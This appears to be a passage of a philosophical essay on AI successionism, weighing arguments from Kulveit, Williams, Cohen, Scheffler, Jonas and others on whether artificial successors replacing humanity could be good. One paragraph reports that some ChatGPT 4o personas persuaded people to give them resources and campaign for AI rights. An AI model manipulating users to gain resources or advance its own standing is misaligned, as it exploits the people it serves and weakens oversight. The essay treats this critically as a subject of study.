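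Other measures have the same problem. Maximizing entropy would leave a uniform gas, and minimizing it would leave a perfectly ordered, frozen universe where nothing moves. Intelligence sounds safer, but perhaps only because there is no agreed formula for it, so we can't check what its maximum would look like. The paperclip machine is an extreme case of the same mistake, since the quantity it maximizes is more obviously worthless.

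Defenders of succession can reply that they don't need to maximise anything, so they have no formula that could be pushed to an absurd extreme. Someone might spend years with a particular artificial mind, find it wise, funny and kind, and prefer it as an heir to any child they might have had. They would be making the kind of judgment we already make about people.

This reply answers the objection to succession, but it also makes the idea more demanding. The person in the example chose an heir for its wisdom, humour and kindness, which are human standards, and would have rejected one that lacked them. Yudkowsky's argument applies here too. He holds that improving on human morals requires a criterion of improvement, and that the only one we have is in our own brains.

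Judgment can also go wrong. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of the AI model ChatGPT 4o persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A mind that seems wise and kind after years of conversation may only be very good at seeming that way.

### Why the idea spreads

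Kulveit mainly explains why people come to believe in AI succession, whether or not the belief is true. He thinks many people who build AI feel a painful conflict because they know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they are working to speed it up and want to see themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will make human achievements obsolete, dread a catastrophe, and worry about being on the losing side of history. Most of them have learned from the past few centuries that technology makes life better.

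Successionism is attractive because it eases all these tensions at once. If AI is our rightful heir, the people building it are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit argues that no one has to invent such an ideology. People combine ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and the thought of machines as our children, and the combinations that bring the most relief tend to spread. He admits that people can relieve the tension in other ways, such as by telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

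This account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment showing how many successionists came to their view this way. Some may never have felt the conflict, because they were always optimistic about technology.

Even if the account is correct, it doesn't refute successionism, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. A nervous passenger may believe that a plane is safe because the belief is comforting, and still be right. Opponents of successionism may have similar motives. It is flattering for humans to think that nothing could replace them, and exciting to think that one belongs to the few who have seen the coming disaster. If such motives were enough to refute a belief, they would refute both sides.

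People's motives for believing something affect how much we should learn from their believing it. An engineer at an AI company might say that it would be fine for AI to replace us. If that opinion would appeal to people in the engineer's position whether or not it was true, their agreement is weak evidence for it, despite their expertise, and we have to examine the arguments themselves.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false as well as dangerous. One of his reasons is that its supporters often fail to distinguish two claims. The modest claim is that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, which Alexander accepts and Soares could accept. The bolder claim is that the succession we are likely to get, if we do nothing to prevent it, will be good. To support the bolder claim, successionists would need evidence about what the AIs that companies are building will care about once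 they no longer depend on us.

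## Reasons to keep humans even if their successors were better

Suppose successionists could show that our successors would be conscious, kind and curious, that they would live better than we do, and that nobody would have to die early to make room for them. Many people would still not want humanity to end. Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for this attitude, which implies that there could be no good reason for it.

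### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, on the model of "racism", and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. It means giving less weight to a creature's interests merely because of its species. Singer applied the term mainly to people who eat animals or experiment on them, and Larry Page later applied it to people who prefer humans to digital minds. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Page asked why consciousness in a machine should be worth less than ours, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

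Page has a strong point about machines that already exist. If a digital mind can suffer, "it's only a machine" is no better an excuse for hurting it than "it's only a dog". But the quarrel was also about which minds should exist in the future. A couple who have a child instead of building a happy robot do not wrong the robot, because it never exists. Someone can therefore give equal weight to the interests of every existing mind and still want their own species to carry on. Since that wish mistreats nobody, a critic would have to object that it has no justification.

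### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams thought the wish needed no justification from outside human life. His late lecture *The Human Prejudice* argues roughly as follows:

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, are important or unimportant.
2. Humans are important to us, and "it's a human being" works as a reason in our moral thinking without a further reason behind it.
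3. The properties that critics would put in its place, such as rationality and self-awareness, have no better backing, because the universe does not favour them either.
4. So loyalty to our species is a coherent ethical attitude, and reason does not require us to give it up.

Williams supports the second step by noting that when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are. He supports the third by pointing to insects, whose spread and variety are as spectacular as anything in evolution. When we rate culture and technology above that, we express the same preference that critics want us to justify.

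Williams then imagines visitors from space. If they propose to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. A harder case involves aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams also considers aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and Williams expects the utilitarians to collaborate. He thinks the question that remains is "Which side are you on?"

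Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post defending animal experiments, quotes this question but puts it to people facing a malevolent invader, a case in which almost everybody would give the same answer. It also argues that aliens with morals would never experiment on us, because they would recognise us as fellow moral agents. That may be true of experiments, but Williams's aliens could respect us as moral agents and still conclude, with regret, that things would go better without us. Derek Shiller reaches much the same conclusion.

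Singer answers Williams, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us, but he would accept the verdict if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. This concession is limited, because it concerns preventing terrible things, whereas the successors in question would merely be happier than we are. A person could accept the end of humanity to spare others a great deal of torture but refuse it for a rise in average welfare from 50 to 60.

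Julian Savulescu says that people could justifiably resist aliens who tried to kill them, because self-interest can give them reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be *morally* right. Williams's view can also explain why a childless woman of 90 would join the resistance for the sake of humans in the next century, but self-interest can't, because she has nothing to gain from their existence.

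But Williams's example mixes loyalty with other reasons, because the aliens impose their plan and people have a right to resist that whether or not species matters. To isolate loyalty, imagine that the aliens only give advice. They show us convincing evidence that if we stopped having children, happier beings would live here after us, and they promise to leave if we say no. Many people would say no simply because they want there to be more humans. They could not appeal to their rights, since nobody would be threatening them, or claim that the human future would contain more happiness.

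### Would the same reasoning excuse racism?

A white supremacist can also say "they're one of us" and claim to need no further reason for favoring white people. If loyalty to a group can justify itself, it is hard to see why loyalty to a race cannot.

Williams replies that racism has worked differently in practice. Racists either discriminate without saying why or, when challenged, make false claims about their victims' intelligence or character. The reason "it's a human being" does not rely on such claims. Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history, because a racist could drop the false claims and appeal to race alone. Grau thinks Savulescu misses the point, since Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. But Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference, so Savulescu's question still needs an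 answer.

Williams's better reply is that the victims of racism can answer back. A man who thinks the only question about women or black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can argue with him about how everyone should live. With other animals, Williams says, that is the only question. This difference disappears when the other party is an alien or an intelligent machine, which weakens his argument. Williams acknowledges this himself, saying that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat alien visitors would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

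The remaining difference is in what people use their loyalty for. Williams observes that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. A small nation that keeps its language alive under a powerful neighbour isn't doing what the defenders of apartheid did, though both appeal to "us". Humans facing far superior successors would be in the small nation's position. On this reasoning, they would be justified in refusing to disappear, but not in enslaving conscious machines or treating their pain as unimportant. Williams does not develop this answer, and he knew that lies and violence often go with group loyalty.

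The opposite view, that better minds should replace worse ones, also raises the awkward question of whether some humans have higher moral status than others. Savulescu is inclined to grade moral status by capacities, and Grau quotes him accepting that on such a view smarter people "DO have more of a right to live". Someone who holds that all humans have equal status, regardless of intelligence, needs either a threshold that nearly everyone passes or some appeal to our common humanity.

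### What kind of thing is a human?

Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. Being human is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with other humans, and neither seems to deserve loyalty. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) reports that transhumanists also tend to see nothing special in being human if it only means belonging to *Homo sapiens*.

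Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests to him that species doesn't matter to us. But Grau thinks we would still regard our silicon friends as human, because the idea of humanity that matters in ethics is the everyday one, which people had long before they knew about genes.

This is a good defence of Williams, but it also lets some successors count as one of us. If a colleague can turn out to be made of silicon and remain one of us, then a great-granddaughter with edited genes and a computer link in her brain probably can too. Belonging seems to depend on a shared way of life, in which people grow up, fall ill, raise children and bury their dead. A posthuman who did most of these things could claim our loyalty. A mind switched on in a data centre last year, which could copy itself a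 million times in a morning, would have a weaker claim even if it were kinder than any of us.

### A reason to break ties

Savulescu later took a more sympathetic view of loyalty to humans. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) compare it with the special concern that people have for family, friends and compatriots. They modify Williams's burning building example to test how strong a reason this loyalty could provide.

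In one version, the people trapped inside are permanently unconscious. Pugh and colleagues think we would feel much less need to mobilise every resource, so we are moved in Williams's original case mostly because the victims are persons. In another, a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent alien in the other, and there is time to save only one. They think we must save the alien. But if the human is conscious, it seems permissible to choose the human. They suggest this may be because humans have developed their distinctive capacities together, over a history they share with nobody else.

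On their account, loyalty to humans is a weak reason that can break a tie between two lives, but it applies only once we have met our stricter duties to all persons.

Still, choosing whom to rescue is different from choosing who will exist. Both victims in the fire would lose their lives, and each has a claim on the rescuer. Merely possible machines have no such claim, so there may be no stricter duty to outweigh loyalty to humans, and even a weak reason to favour humans could be enough. But merely possible humans have no claim either, and partiality towards existing members of a group does not obviously include a reason to produce more of them, just as a man can be devoted to his brothers without wishing his parents had had another son.

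### Cohen's conservatism

In an essay published in 2011, after his death, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. This offers a reason to keep humans that does not depend on favouring people. Pugh and colleagues explain the two attitudes on which Cohen bases his defence.

One of the two attitudes Cohen describes is valuing a particular thing for itself. Suppose engineers could build a more magnificent Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using its site. Many people would want to keep the one at Giza because they value that pyramid, and not just how beautiful and grand it is. The other attitude is personal valuing, in which an object matters because of its connection with someone. A family may keep a battered dining table because a dead grandfather made it, even though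 a new table would be better in every way a stranger could see.

Cohen thinks we have two reasons to preserve humanity. Humans are valuable creatures, which is a reason for anyone to preserve them, and we have the additional reason "that they are us". He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, because he suggests that traits such as envy may be part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish.

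Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh this bias and justify replacing something valuable, although we should still regret the loss. His argument is therefore most persuasive when successors would be only somewhat better than we are. Its implications are less clear for successors with a welfare of 5,000.

Critics suspect that Cohen's view is merely status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we happen to have. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed checking for this bias by imagining the change in reverse. If successors with a welfare of 60 already lived here, surely no one would propose replacing them with humans at 50. But this doesn't show that Cohen is inconsistent, because he would also tell the successors to keep what they had. He claims that a thing's existence gives us a reason to keep it, not that it is better than its replacement.

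The reversal does show that Cohen's argument has little to do with humans in particular, since it is a reason to keep whoever already exists. A Neanderthal could have used it against us, and once successors had taken over, it would count against any plan to bring humans back in their place.

Humanity also differs from a pyramid because its parts don't last. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, whatever we decide about successors. So the thing Cohen wants to keep must survive a complete change of members. An orchestra can replace its players one at a time, change its instruments and repertoire, and still be the same orchestra after 200 years. But if its owners replaced all the players at once with better ones, it would be a different orchestra, even if it kept the name.

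On this comparison, a slow transformation into posthumans could satisfy Cohen, at least if enough continued from one generation to the next, but a population of machines built from scratch would not. Pugh and colleagues make the related point that enhancement usually aims to improve humans rather than replace them. Longer lives might even be the conservative choice, since ageing destroys the memory, senses and strength that we already value. Cohen's remark about envy is harder to reconcile with this view. Someone who wants to keep all of human nature, including its faults, may find that posthumans have lost too much of it.

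### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and compares it with wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. As Fanciullo (2024) summarises his argument in *Why prevent human extinction?*, the right response to something with final value includes being disposed to ensure its survival. On this view, we have a moral reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on adding up the happiness of future people. Frick allows that very bad lives could outweigh this reason, and he wants humanity to flourish rather than merely survive.

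Whether posthumans would satisfy Frick depends on what gives humanity its final value. If it is our capacities for things like language and art, posthumans and machines could have them too, and a successor could take over our final value. But we don't usually treat the things on Frick's list this way. We wouldn't say we had saved Welsh culture if we let it die out and founded a richer culture in its place, even if both had poetry and song. If humanity is valuable in the way a culture is, creating successors would add a second valuable thing without preserving the first.

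### Scheffler's doomsday

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might see no point in continuing the work, since the cure would come too late to help many people. Scheffler thinks people could also lose interest in less obvious activities, such as writing history, composing music and even having children.

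He adds a version without violence, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. No one dies early or loses a child, but he expects people to lose heart in the same way. If so, people who have not been born, and whom we will never meet, matter to us more than we realise, and much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live after us.

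Scheffler's argument faces an obvious difficulty, because we already know humanity will end. He discusses a scene in *Annie Hall* in which a boy, Alvy Singer, refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because Alvy is wrong to be discouraged. If an end in billions of years gives us no reason to stop doing homework, it isn't obvious why an end next century should make cancer research pointless for those it could still help. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in a reply published alongside Scheffler's argument, suggests that people facing doomsday might recover their sense of purpose and find reason to comfort and care for one another. Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction about how people would react, and an invented case cannot confirm it.

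Suppose happy successors will arrive as the last humans die. The cancer researcher would be no better off, because machines don't get cancer. A composer might feel differently if the successors loved music and kept playing hers. A historian might be glad of careful readers, even artificial ones, though that would depend on whether they saw human history as their own past or read it as we read about ants. Posthuman descendants would reassure people more than machines would, since they would be our children's children and would probably inherit our quarrels and our songs. But no successor could fully reassure a monk whose work is to hand on a form of human devotion, or parents who hope for grandchildren.

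Fanciullo reports that Scheffler also thinks the value of humanity gives us reasons, whatever our attachments, to extend "the chain of human generations" under conditions in which people can flourish. Posthumans would break this chain if "human" is meant narrowly. If it is meant broadly, the chain could continue even if each generation were a little less like us than the last.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, whom Fanciullo also discusses, think that letting humanity die out would wrong the past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species, because those sacrifices would then not have been worthwhile. But a woman who went hungry so that her children could eat achieved her aim, and it seems odd that an extinction 400 years later could undo that. People who died for liberty or scientific knowledge might count free and learned successors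 as a success. Those who died for their nation or their faith might not, but they might not count many of the humans alive today as a success either. This argument differs from the one about unfinished business, since a sacrifice can be worthwhile without being part of an unfinished project.

### How much could humanity's value weigh?

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all think that humanity's survival has some value in addition to the welfare of the people who will live. Fanciullo argues against them as a group and asks how much additional value it has.

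The value of humanity's survival can't be unlimited. If every future person were certain to be miserable, extinction would be better than survival. Fanciullo expects nearly everyone to say the same if every future life were just barely not worth living. But if every life were barely worth living, survival would be better than extinction. He then imagines starting with lives barely worth living and making them slightly worse, one at a time, until none is worth living. At some point, survival must stop being better than extinction.

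If only welfare counts, humanity's survival is better than its extinction only while total welfare is above zero. Someone who believes humanity also has a special value has two main options. They can say that survival stops being better as soon as total welfare drops below zero, but then the special value is so small that a single slightly worse life outweighs it. Or they can say that survival remains better somewhat below zero, but then they have to say how far below, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose.

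They might reply that the two outcomes can't be compared so exactly. Derek Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It seems that neither was, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper from Einstein would not have put him ahead. Extinction and a future of slightly bad lives may be related in the same way. Fanciullo answers that this only moves the problem, since carrying on must at some point become definitely worse than extinction, and any choice of that point would be just as arbitrary.

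Fanciullo admits he hasn't proved that humanity has no additional value, but he thinks we should be suspicious of a value whose weight we can't determine when a simpler view is available. But the simpler view looks exact mainly because his example gives every life a definite level of welfare. In practice, nobody can say precisely where a life stops being worth living, or how much boredom a great friendship makes up for, and we don't conclude that friendship has no value. A person may be sure that a concert is worth queuing ten minutes for, but not ten days, without knowing where the limit lies.

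His question is more damaging when successors are the alternative. In the earlier example, the successor future was better by about 10¹⁵ units of welfare, so humanity's additional value would have to exceed that, or about 10 units for every future human life. If the value belongs to humanity as a whole and stays fixed, a future ten times as long would make the successors' advantage ten times as large, and the value would no longer be enough. If it grows with the number of humans, the defender is in effect adding a bonus to each human life for being human, which Page would say is exactly what he meant by "specieist".

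Frick can avoid this problem by denying that we should respond to final value by adding it to a total. We keep the Great Pyramid because we think some things deserve protection and should be destroyed only for a very strong reason, not because it scores higher than a proposed shopping centre. This answer sets no exact threshold, but its defenders should be able to say roughly what reason would be strong enough. The certainty that humans would be miserable would presumably be enough, while a 20% gain in average welfare might not be.

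Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to protect humanity without appealing to any value besides well-being. Hong considers AIs that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. He argues that if we ought always to bring about the best outcome, every existing theory that values only well-being would give the AIs all the resources. He therefore proposes a new theory, based on intuitions about fairness and diversity, on which we should not replace all of humanity. Fairness seems a natural objection to starving living people for the sake of happier machines, but it is less obvious how a group would be treated unfairly if its members freely chose not to have children.

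### Jonas and the duty to keep responsibility in the world

Hans Jonas argues that it would be wrong for humanity to choose to die out, even if the decision were unanimous and painless. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) tells us to act so that our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas bases this principle on our capacity for responsibility. He thinks that anyone who has this capacity has a duty to make sure that it continues to exist in the world, and he holds that this duty comes before all our other responsibilities. He does not derive the principle from the rights of future people, who do not yet exist to have any.

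The doubtful step in Jonas's argument is from having the capacity for responsibility to having a duty to preserve that capacity. If I make a promise I must keep it, but that gives me no duty to ensure that there will always be people who make promises. Similarly, if every responsible being disappeared, nobody would be left to neglect a responsibility. Jonas replies that life itself has purposes, and that whoever is able to protect it has a duty to do so. This gives readers who accept it a reason to think the world should not lose its protectors, but readers who think we owe nature nothing will find the argument circular.

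Jonas's imperative, taken literally, rules out every successor because it refers to human life. He also opposed using technology to remake human nature. But his reasoning is about responsibility, and it seems to allow any being capable of responsibility.

A machine would need more than good conduct to be responsible. A thermostat keeps a baby's room at a safe temperature without being responsible for the baby. Jonas's model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn, whose helplessness is reason enough for the parent to care for it. A responsible machine would have to recognise that kind of reason, be able to ignore it, and answer for what it did. In his earlier work on biology, Jonas argued that living things have concerns of their own because they must constantly work to stay alive, and that a machine regulating itself by feedback has none. If he was right, a machine that could not die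 or be harmed might carry out every duty without having anything at stake. It isn't clear, though, that a responsible being must have something to lose, since we would not think a doctor less responsible for her patients if she became immune to every disease.

Jonas would in any case refuse to risk replacing humans. He held that when technology could have catastrophic results, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one, and that no one may gamble with humanity's existence. A 90 per cent chance that machines were capable of responsibility would not have satisfied him. Posthuman descendants would be less of a risk, because they would come from beings known to have that capacity, but altering their emotions could still destroy it.

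### Plain attachment

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery argues from a preference for her own kind, which she thinks biology has built into her. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about her species. She does not claim that humanity is valuable from any point of view but ours. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but says that this misses the point. She objects to successionists telling her to be happy about humanity's replacement.

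One commenter asks why a built-in preference for humans should count for anything. He also has a built-in preference for defeating and hurting people who oppose him, he says, and he works hard to suppress it. Another commenter objects that some drives undermine our other aims, while other preferences can be kept without giving up anything else. The first commenter replies that a preference for humans does conflict with other things he cares about, such as happiness in all its forms and diversity of thought.

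He is right that biology alone justifies nothing. But most people who reflect on their wish to hurt opponents are ashamed of it, while most who reflect on their love for their families are not. Panickssery needs her attachment to survive honest reflection, not to follow from some deeper principle, and it may not survive for everyone. A third commenter thinks that most people might, after reflection, come to accept some form of succession and even regard having an unenhanced child as a kind of abuse. If that happened, Panickssery's defence would no longer apply to many people.

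One weakness of the comparison with families is that Panickssery knows her relatives, and killing them would wrong them, whereas the humans who would live in the year 5000 are strangers who may never exist. A closer comparison is a couple who could use a donated embryo with excellent prospects but decide to have a child of their own, who will probably be a little less healthy and happy. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence counts against their choice, yet few people would condemn it, and most would not ask the couple to prove that their own genes were better. If this comparison is fair, attachment makes it permissible for humans to continue their line, but not obligatory, and it gives no grounds for blaming another couple who preferred the donated embryo.

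An outsider also has no reason to share the preference. In the comments, Panickssery says that she values her own family more than a reader's, but that it would be strange to expect the reader to value her family more too. She does expect people to agree that everyone has the right to prefer their own family, and to share her wish that the species survive. That may be enough for politics, where what most people want matters a good deal. It would not persuade Williams's aliens, who could fully understand why humans are fond of humans and still think the universe would be better off without them.

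Some commenters would extend their attachments beyond humans. The commenter who suppresses his wish to hurt people points out that humans can love beings who aren't their kin, and that we might create some who deserve our love more than we do. He would want to meet them first, and to feel the same joy he feels when watching a child play and learn.

Panickssery would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the one after. She compares this with our evolution from apelike ancestors. She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would even consider letting her family live and evolve at great speed inside a computer, if every generation in between had a full life. She is unsure about editing herself, gene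 by gene, into her remote descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step and approve of it.

The result of this test depends on when the approval must come. Some people resist the changes that make them adults but are glad of them ten years later. Many ordinary changes in human values would have failed the test if each generation had to approve of the next before it arrived. But if later approval is enough, the clever llamas could also pass, since they would certainly approve of themselves.

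## Whose standards decide whether the future is good or grand

If clever llamas displaced chimps and ran the world, the llamas would approve of the result and the chimps would not. Which of them is right is partly a question for metaethics, which studies whether value judgments state facts and, if they do, what makes those facts true. People who argue about humanity's successors often skip these questions, although whether a future without humans counts as good can depend on the answers, whatever the successors are like.

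### Four judges and one civilisation

Suppose humanity has died out peacefully and its successors are the Geometers, a trillion conscious artificial minds devoted to mathematics. One of their theorems can take a thousand years to prove, and they find the result sublime. They have kept our archives and understand them well enough to predict the bar at which a listener will start to cry during a Schubert song. But the crying interests them about as much as a moth circling a lamp interests us, and they see love as a clumsy way of getting infants raised.

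| Judge | Standard | Likely verdict on the Geometers |
|---|---|---|
| Present humans | What people care about now | Mostly a loss, though a few mathematicians would be envious |
| Present humans after full reflection | What people would care about if they knew all the facts and reasoned without mistakes | Probably divided |
| The Geometers | What they care about | Magnificent |
| A standard independent of any mind | Facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks | Unknown, and it could favour either side |

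Present humans are the easiest judges to consult, but they don't agree with one another. Blackford accepts that human capacities and evolved emotions limit what any society can value, and that people throughout history have loved their children and felt some empathy for outsiders. Within those limits, he thinks values vary greatly, and that some conflicts between them in modern societies are permanent. He also points out that human values need not include the value of staying human. A poll on the Geometers would therefore not be unanimous, though the majority against them would probably be large, because nearly everyone values love.

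Some of that majority might be picturing pocket calculators, and would soften their view if they learned that the Geometers feel joy. Asking what people would think after full reflection is attractive for this reason, but they may not all reach the same view. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so its present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after full reflection. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to let their views change.

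That last choice matters a great deal here because following the Geometers' theorems may take a mind like theirs. Bostrom's account of value by acquaintance faces the same difficulty. A woman who acquired such a mind might come back bored by her husband. Counting her new opinion is more or less asking a Geometer, but without it we are relying on someone who cannot follow the mathematics she is judging.

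People may not want to act on the values they would hold after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying their partner a birthday present who suspects that, after ages of ethical thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over anyone else. Most people would still buy the present.

### Why neither side's opinion settles it

The Geometers approve of themselves, but so would almost any civilisation that lasted. Minds that hated their way of life would change it or stop passing it on, and those that remained would mostly have values that suited how they lived. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes a future economy of "ems", human minds running as software, who work hard and reject many of our values. He expects that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". In the same way, we prefer modern Western values to older ones.

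This kind of approval is weak evidence. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a lasting civilisation would approve of itself 99 per cent of the time if its way of life were good and 90 per cent of the time if it were bad. Someone who first thought the two equally likely, and then learned that the Geometers approved of themselves, should raise the chance that their way of life is good from 50 to about 52 per cent. Self-condemnation would be much stronger evidence, lowering the chance to about 9 per cent.

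John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. A Geometer who had once been human and in love would be a better witness than one who had only read about love. But she would still have to be capable of love when she compared the two pleasures, because if she only remembered it, she would be judging something she could no longer feel.

Hanson adds that ems are no stranger than we would seem to our ancestors, which may tempt readers to approve of whatever comes next before knowing what it is. Scott Alexander finds this temptation infuriating. In *Book Review* (2016), his review of Hanson's book, he makes much the same complaint as Yudkowsky, that broad-minded people seldom imagine values bad enough to test their tolerance. He recalls a science-fiction story about a prosperous society that had legalised rape, and says that readers were furious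 with the author for even imagining it. The Geometers are a milder test because they hurt nobody, but a civilisation of torturers might think just as well of itself as they do.

Our dislike of the Geometers is weak evidence too, because our tastes depend on how we happened to evolve. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks what we would value if we had evolved differently. If we were more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them for long. If we were more like social insects, we might value our own survival only as far as it helped the community. Given how we did evolve, we would probably find a loveless world repellent whether or not it was good. If humans would reject 80 per cent of good futures as strange as this one and 95 per cent of bad ones, our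 rejection should lower the probability that the Geometers' world is good only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the Geometers' indifference to love and music is weak evidence that these lack value. A cat is also indifferent to Schubert, and we don't judge his music by that.

### If some things are good whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists believe there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, and the same is true of value in general, both humans and Geometers could be wrong about the Geometers' world, and wiser minds might find out. Those minds might discover that mathematics is the best thing a mind can do and that we were too limited to see it. They might equally discover that love matters more than any theorem, and that the Geometers had discarded it without being able to see its value.

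Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, makes the hopeful argument that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass us at it. This would make a future without humans morally safe only if four things were true: there is an independent truth about value, intelligence leads to it, the minds that find it want to act on it, and nothing prevents them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent.

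The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the movement of many different cultures towards liberal values is some evidence that people can discover moral truths. Nathan Cofnas attributes this trend to the long-run effects of self-interest, but Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks his explanation has a gap. Another explanation, from Forethought's essay, is that industrial and post-industrial economies favour societies with liberal values. If so, the trend might not continue once human labour had no economic value, and we can learn little from it about minds that never needed to earn a living.

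Motivation is a separate problem. Philosophers called internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes a person less inclined to do it. Externalists think someone could sincerely believe it and not care. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalism is true, the Geometers could prove that they ought to have kept love alive without changing how they act. If internalism is true, they might avoid the subject, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity, because they would not want the conclusion to change them.

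Disagreement might also survive every discovery. Many philosophers have defended the claim that moral realism is false if moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, open to evidence and fully informed about all nonmoral facts. Hassan calls this the "Convergence Thesis" in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. If the thesis is true, a permanent disagreement between fully informed humans and Geometers over the moral importance of love would mean that there is no independent moral truth. A realist could answer that one side lacked a capacity it needed, just as a person born deaf might know all the physics of sound and still not know what a melody is like.

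*Science-informed normativity* (2022) treats the issue as one of degree and examines how far beliefs about what we ought to do converge as we understand the world better. This seems a better question about successors, because the answer may vary by topic. Minds with very different histories might all come to agree that agony is bad but never agree on the value of string quartets.

### Street's dilemma

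Street uses the evolution of our values to argue against realism. Natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value, and realists must explain how that influence relates to the truth about value.

If the source of our values has no relation to what is actually valuable, then trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would get there only by luck. Careful thought could not correct our values, because we can test each one only against others that came from the same source.

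Realists about value might say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what was truly valuable. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. On her account, ancestors who felt they had reason to protect their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was accurate. This explains why we have the feeling without appealing to any independent truth about value.

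Realists have continued to defend their view. Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's version of the dilemma, because it doesn't need evolution to have tracked the truth, but runs into another version. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common objection, that Street's reasoning would also make our reasons for *belief* depend on our attitudes, which is much harder to accept. This objection is serious, since Street's own argument relies on scientific beliefs. But beliefs about the physical world differ from beliefs about value, because an animal that misjudges the position of a cliff is likely to fall, and it is hard to name a similar penalty for misjudging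 what is sublime.

Successors would face the dilemma too, even though natural selection did not make them. Street says that any cause raises it if that cause shaped a creature's values deeply enough and science can explain the result without appealing to independent truths about value. The Geometers' passion for mathematics might have come from their ancestors' training, or from centuries of competition that the best provers won. Greater intelligence would make their values more consistent, but they would still be reasoning from the values that history gave them. Human designers could not solve this by building minds that aimed at the truth about value, because they would first need a way to recognise it.

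### Why anti-realism does not mean that anything goes

Anti-realists think value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. Street writes, "Before life began, nothing was valuable." This view may seem to imply that a galaxy of torturers is as good as a galaxy of poets if the torturers think so.

It doesn't follow, partly because people can be wrong by their own standards. On one view, which Street gives as an example, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so in reflective equilibrium, once all their judgments had survived scrutiny in light of the others. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgment would not survive. Similarly, if the Geometers want to understand everything but have dismissed love without ever feeling it, they may be failing at what they care about most.

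Anti-realists can also object to events they will not be there to see. Someone who hates cruelty can hate it even in a civilisation that enjoys it, just as a dying woman can want her grandchildren to be kind. Neither attitude depends on moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone values. But anti-realists can't say that torturers with perfectly consistent values have overlooked a moral fact.

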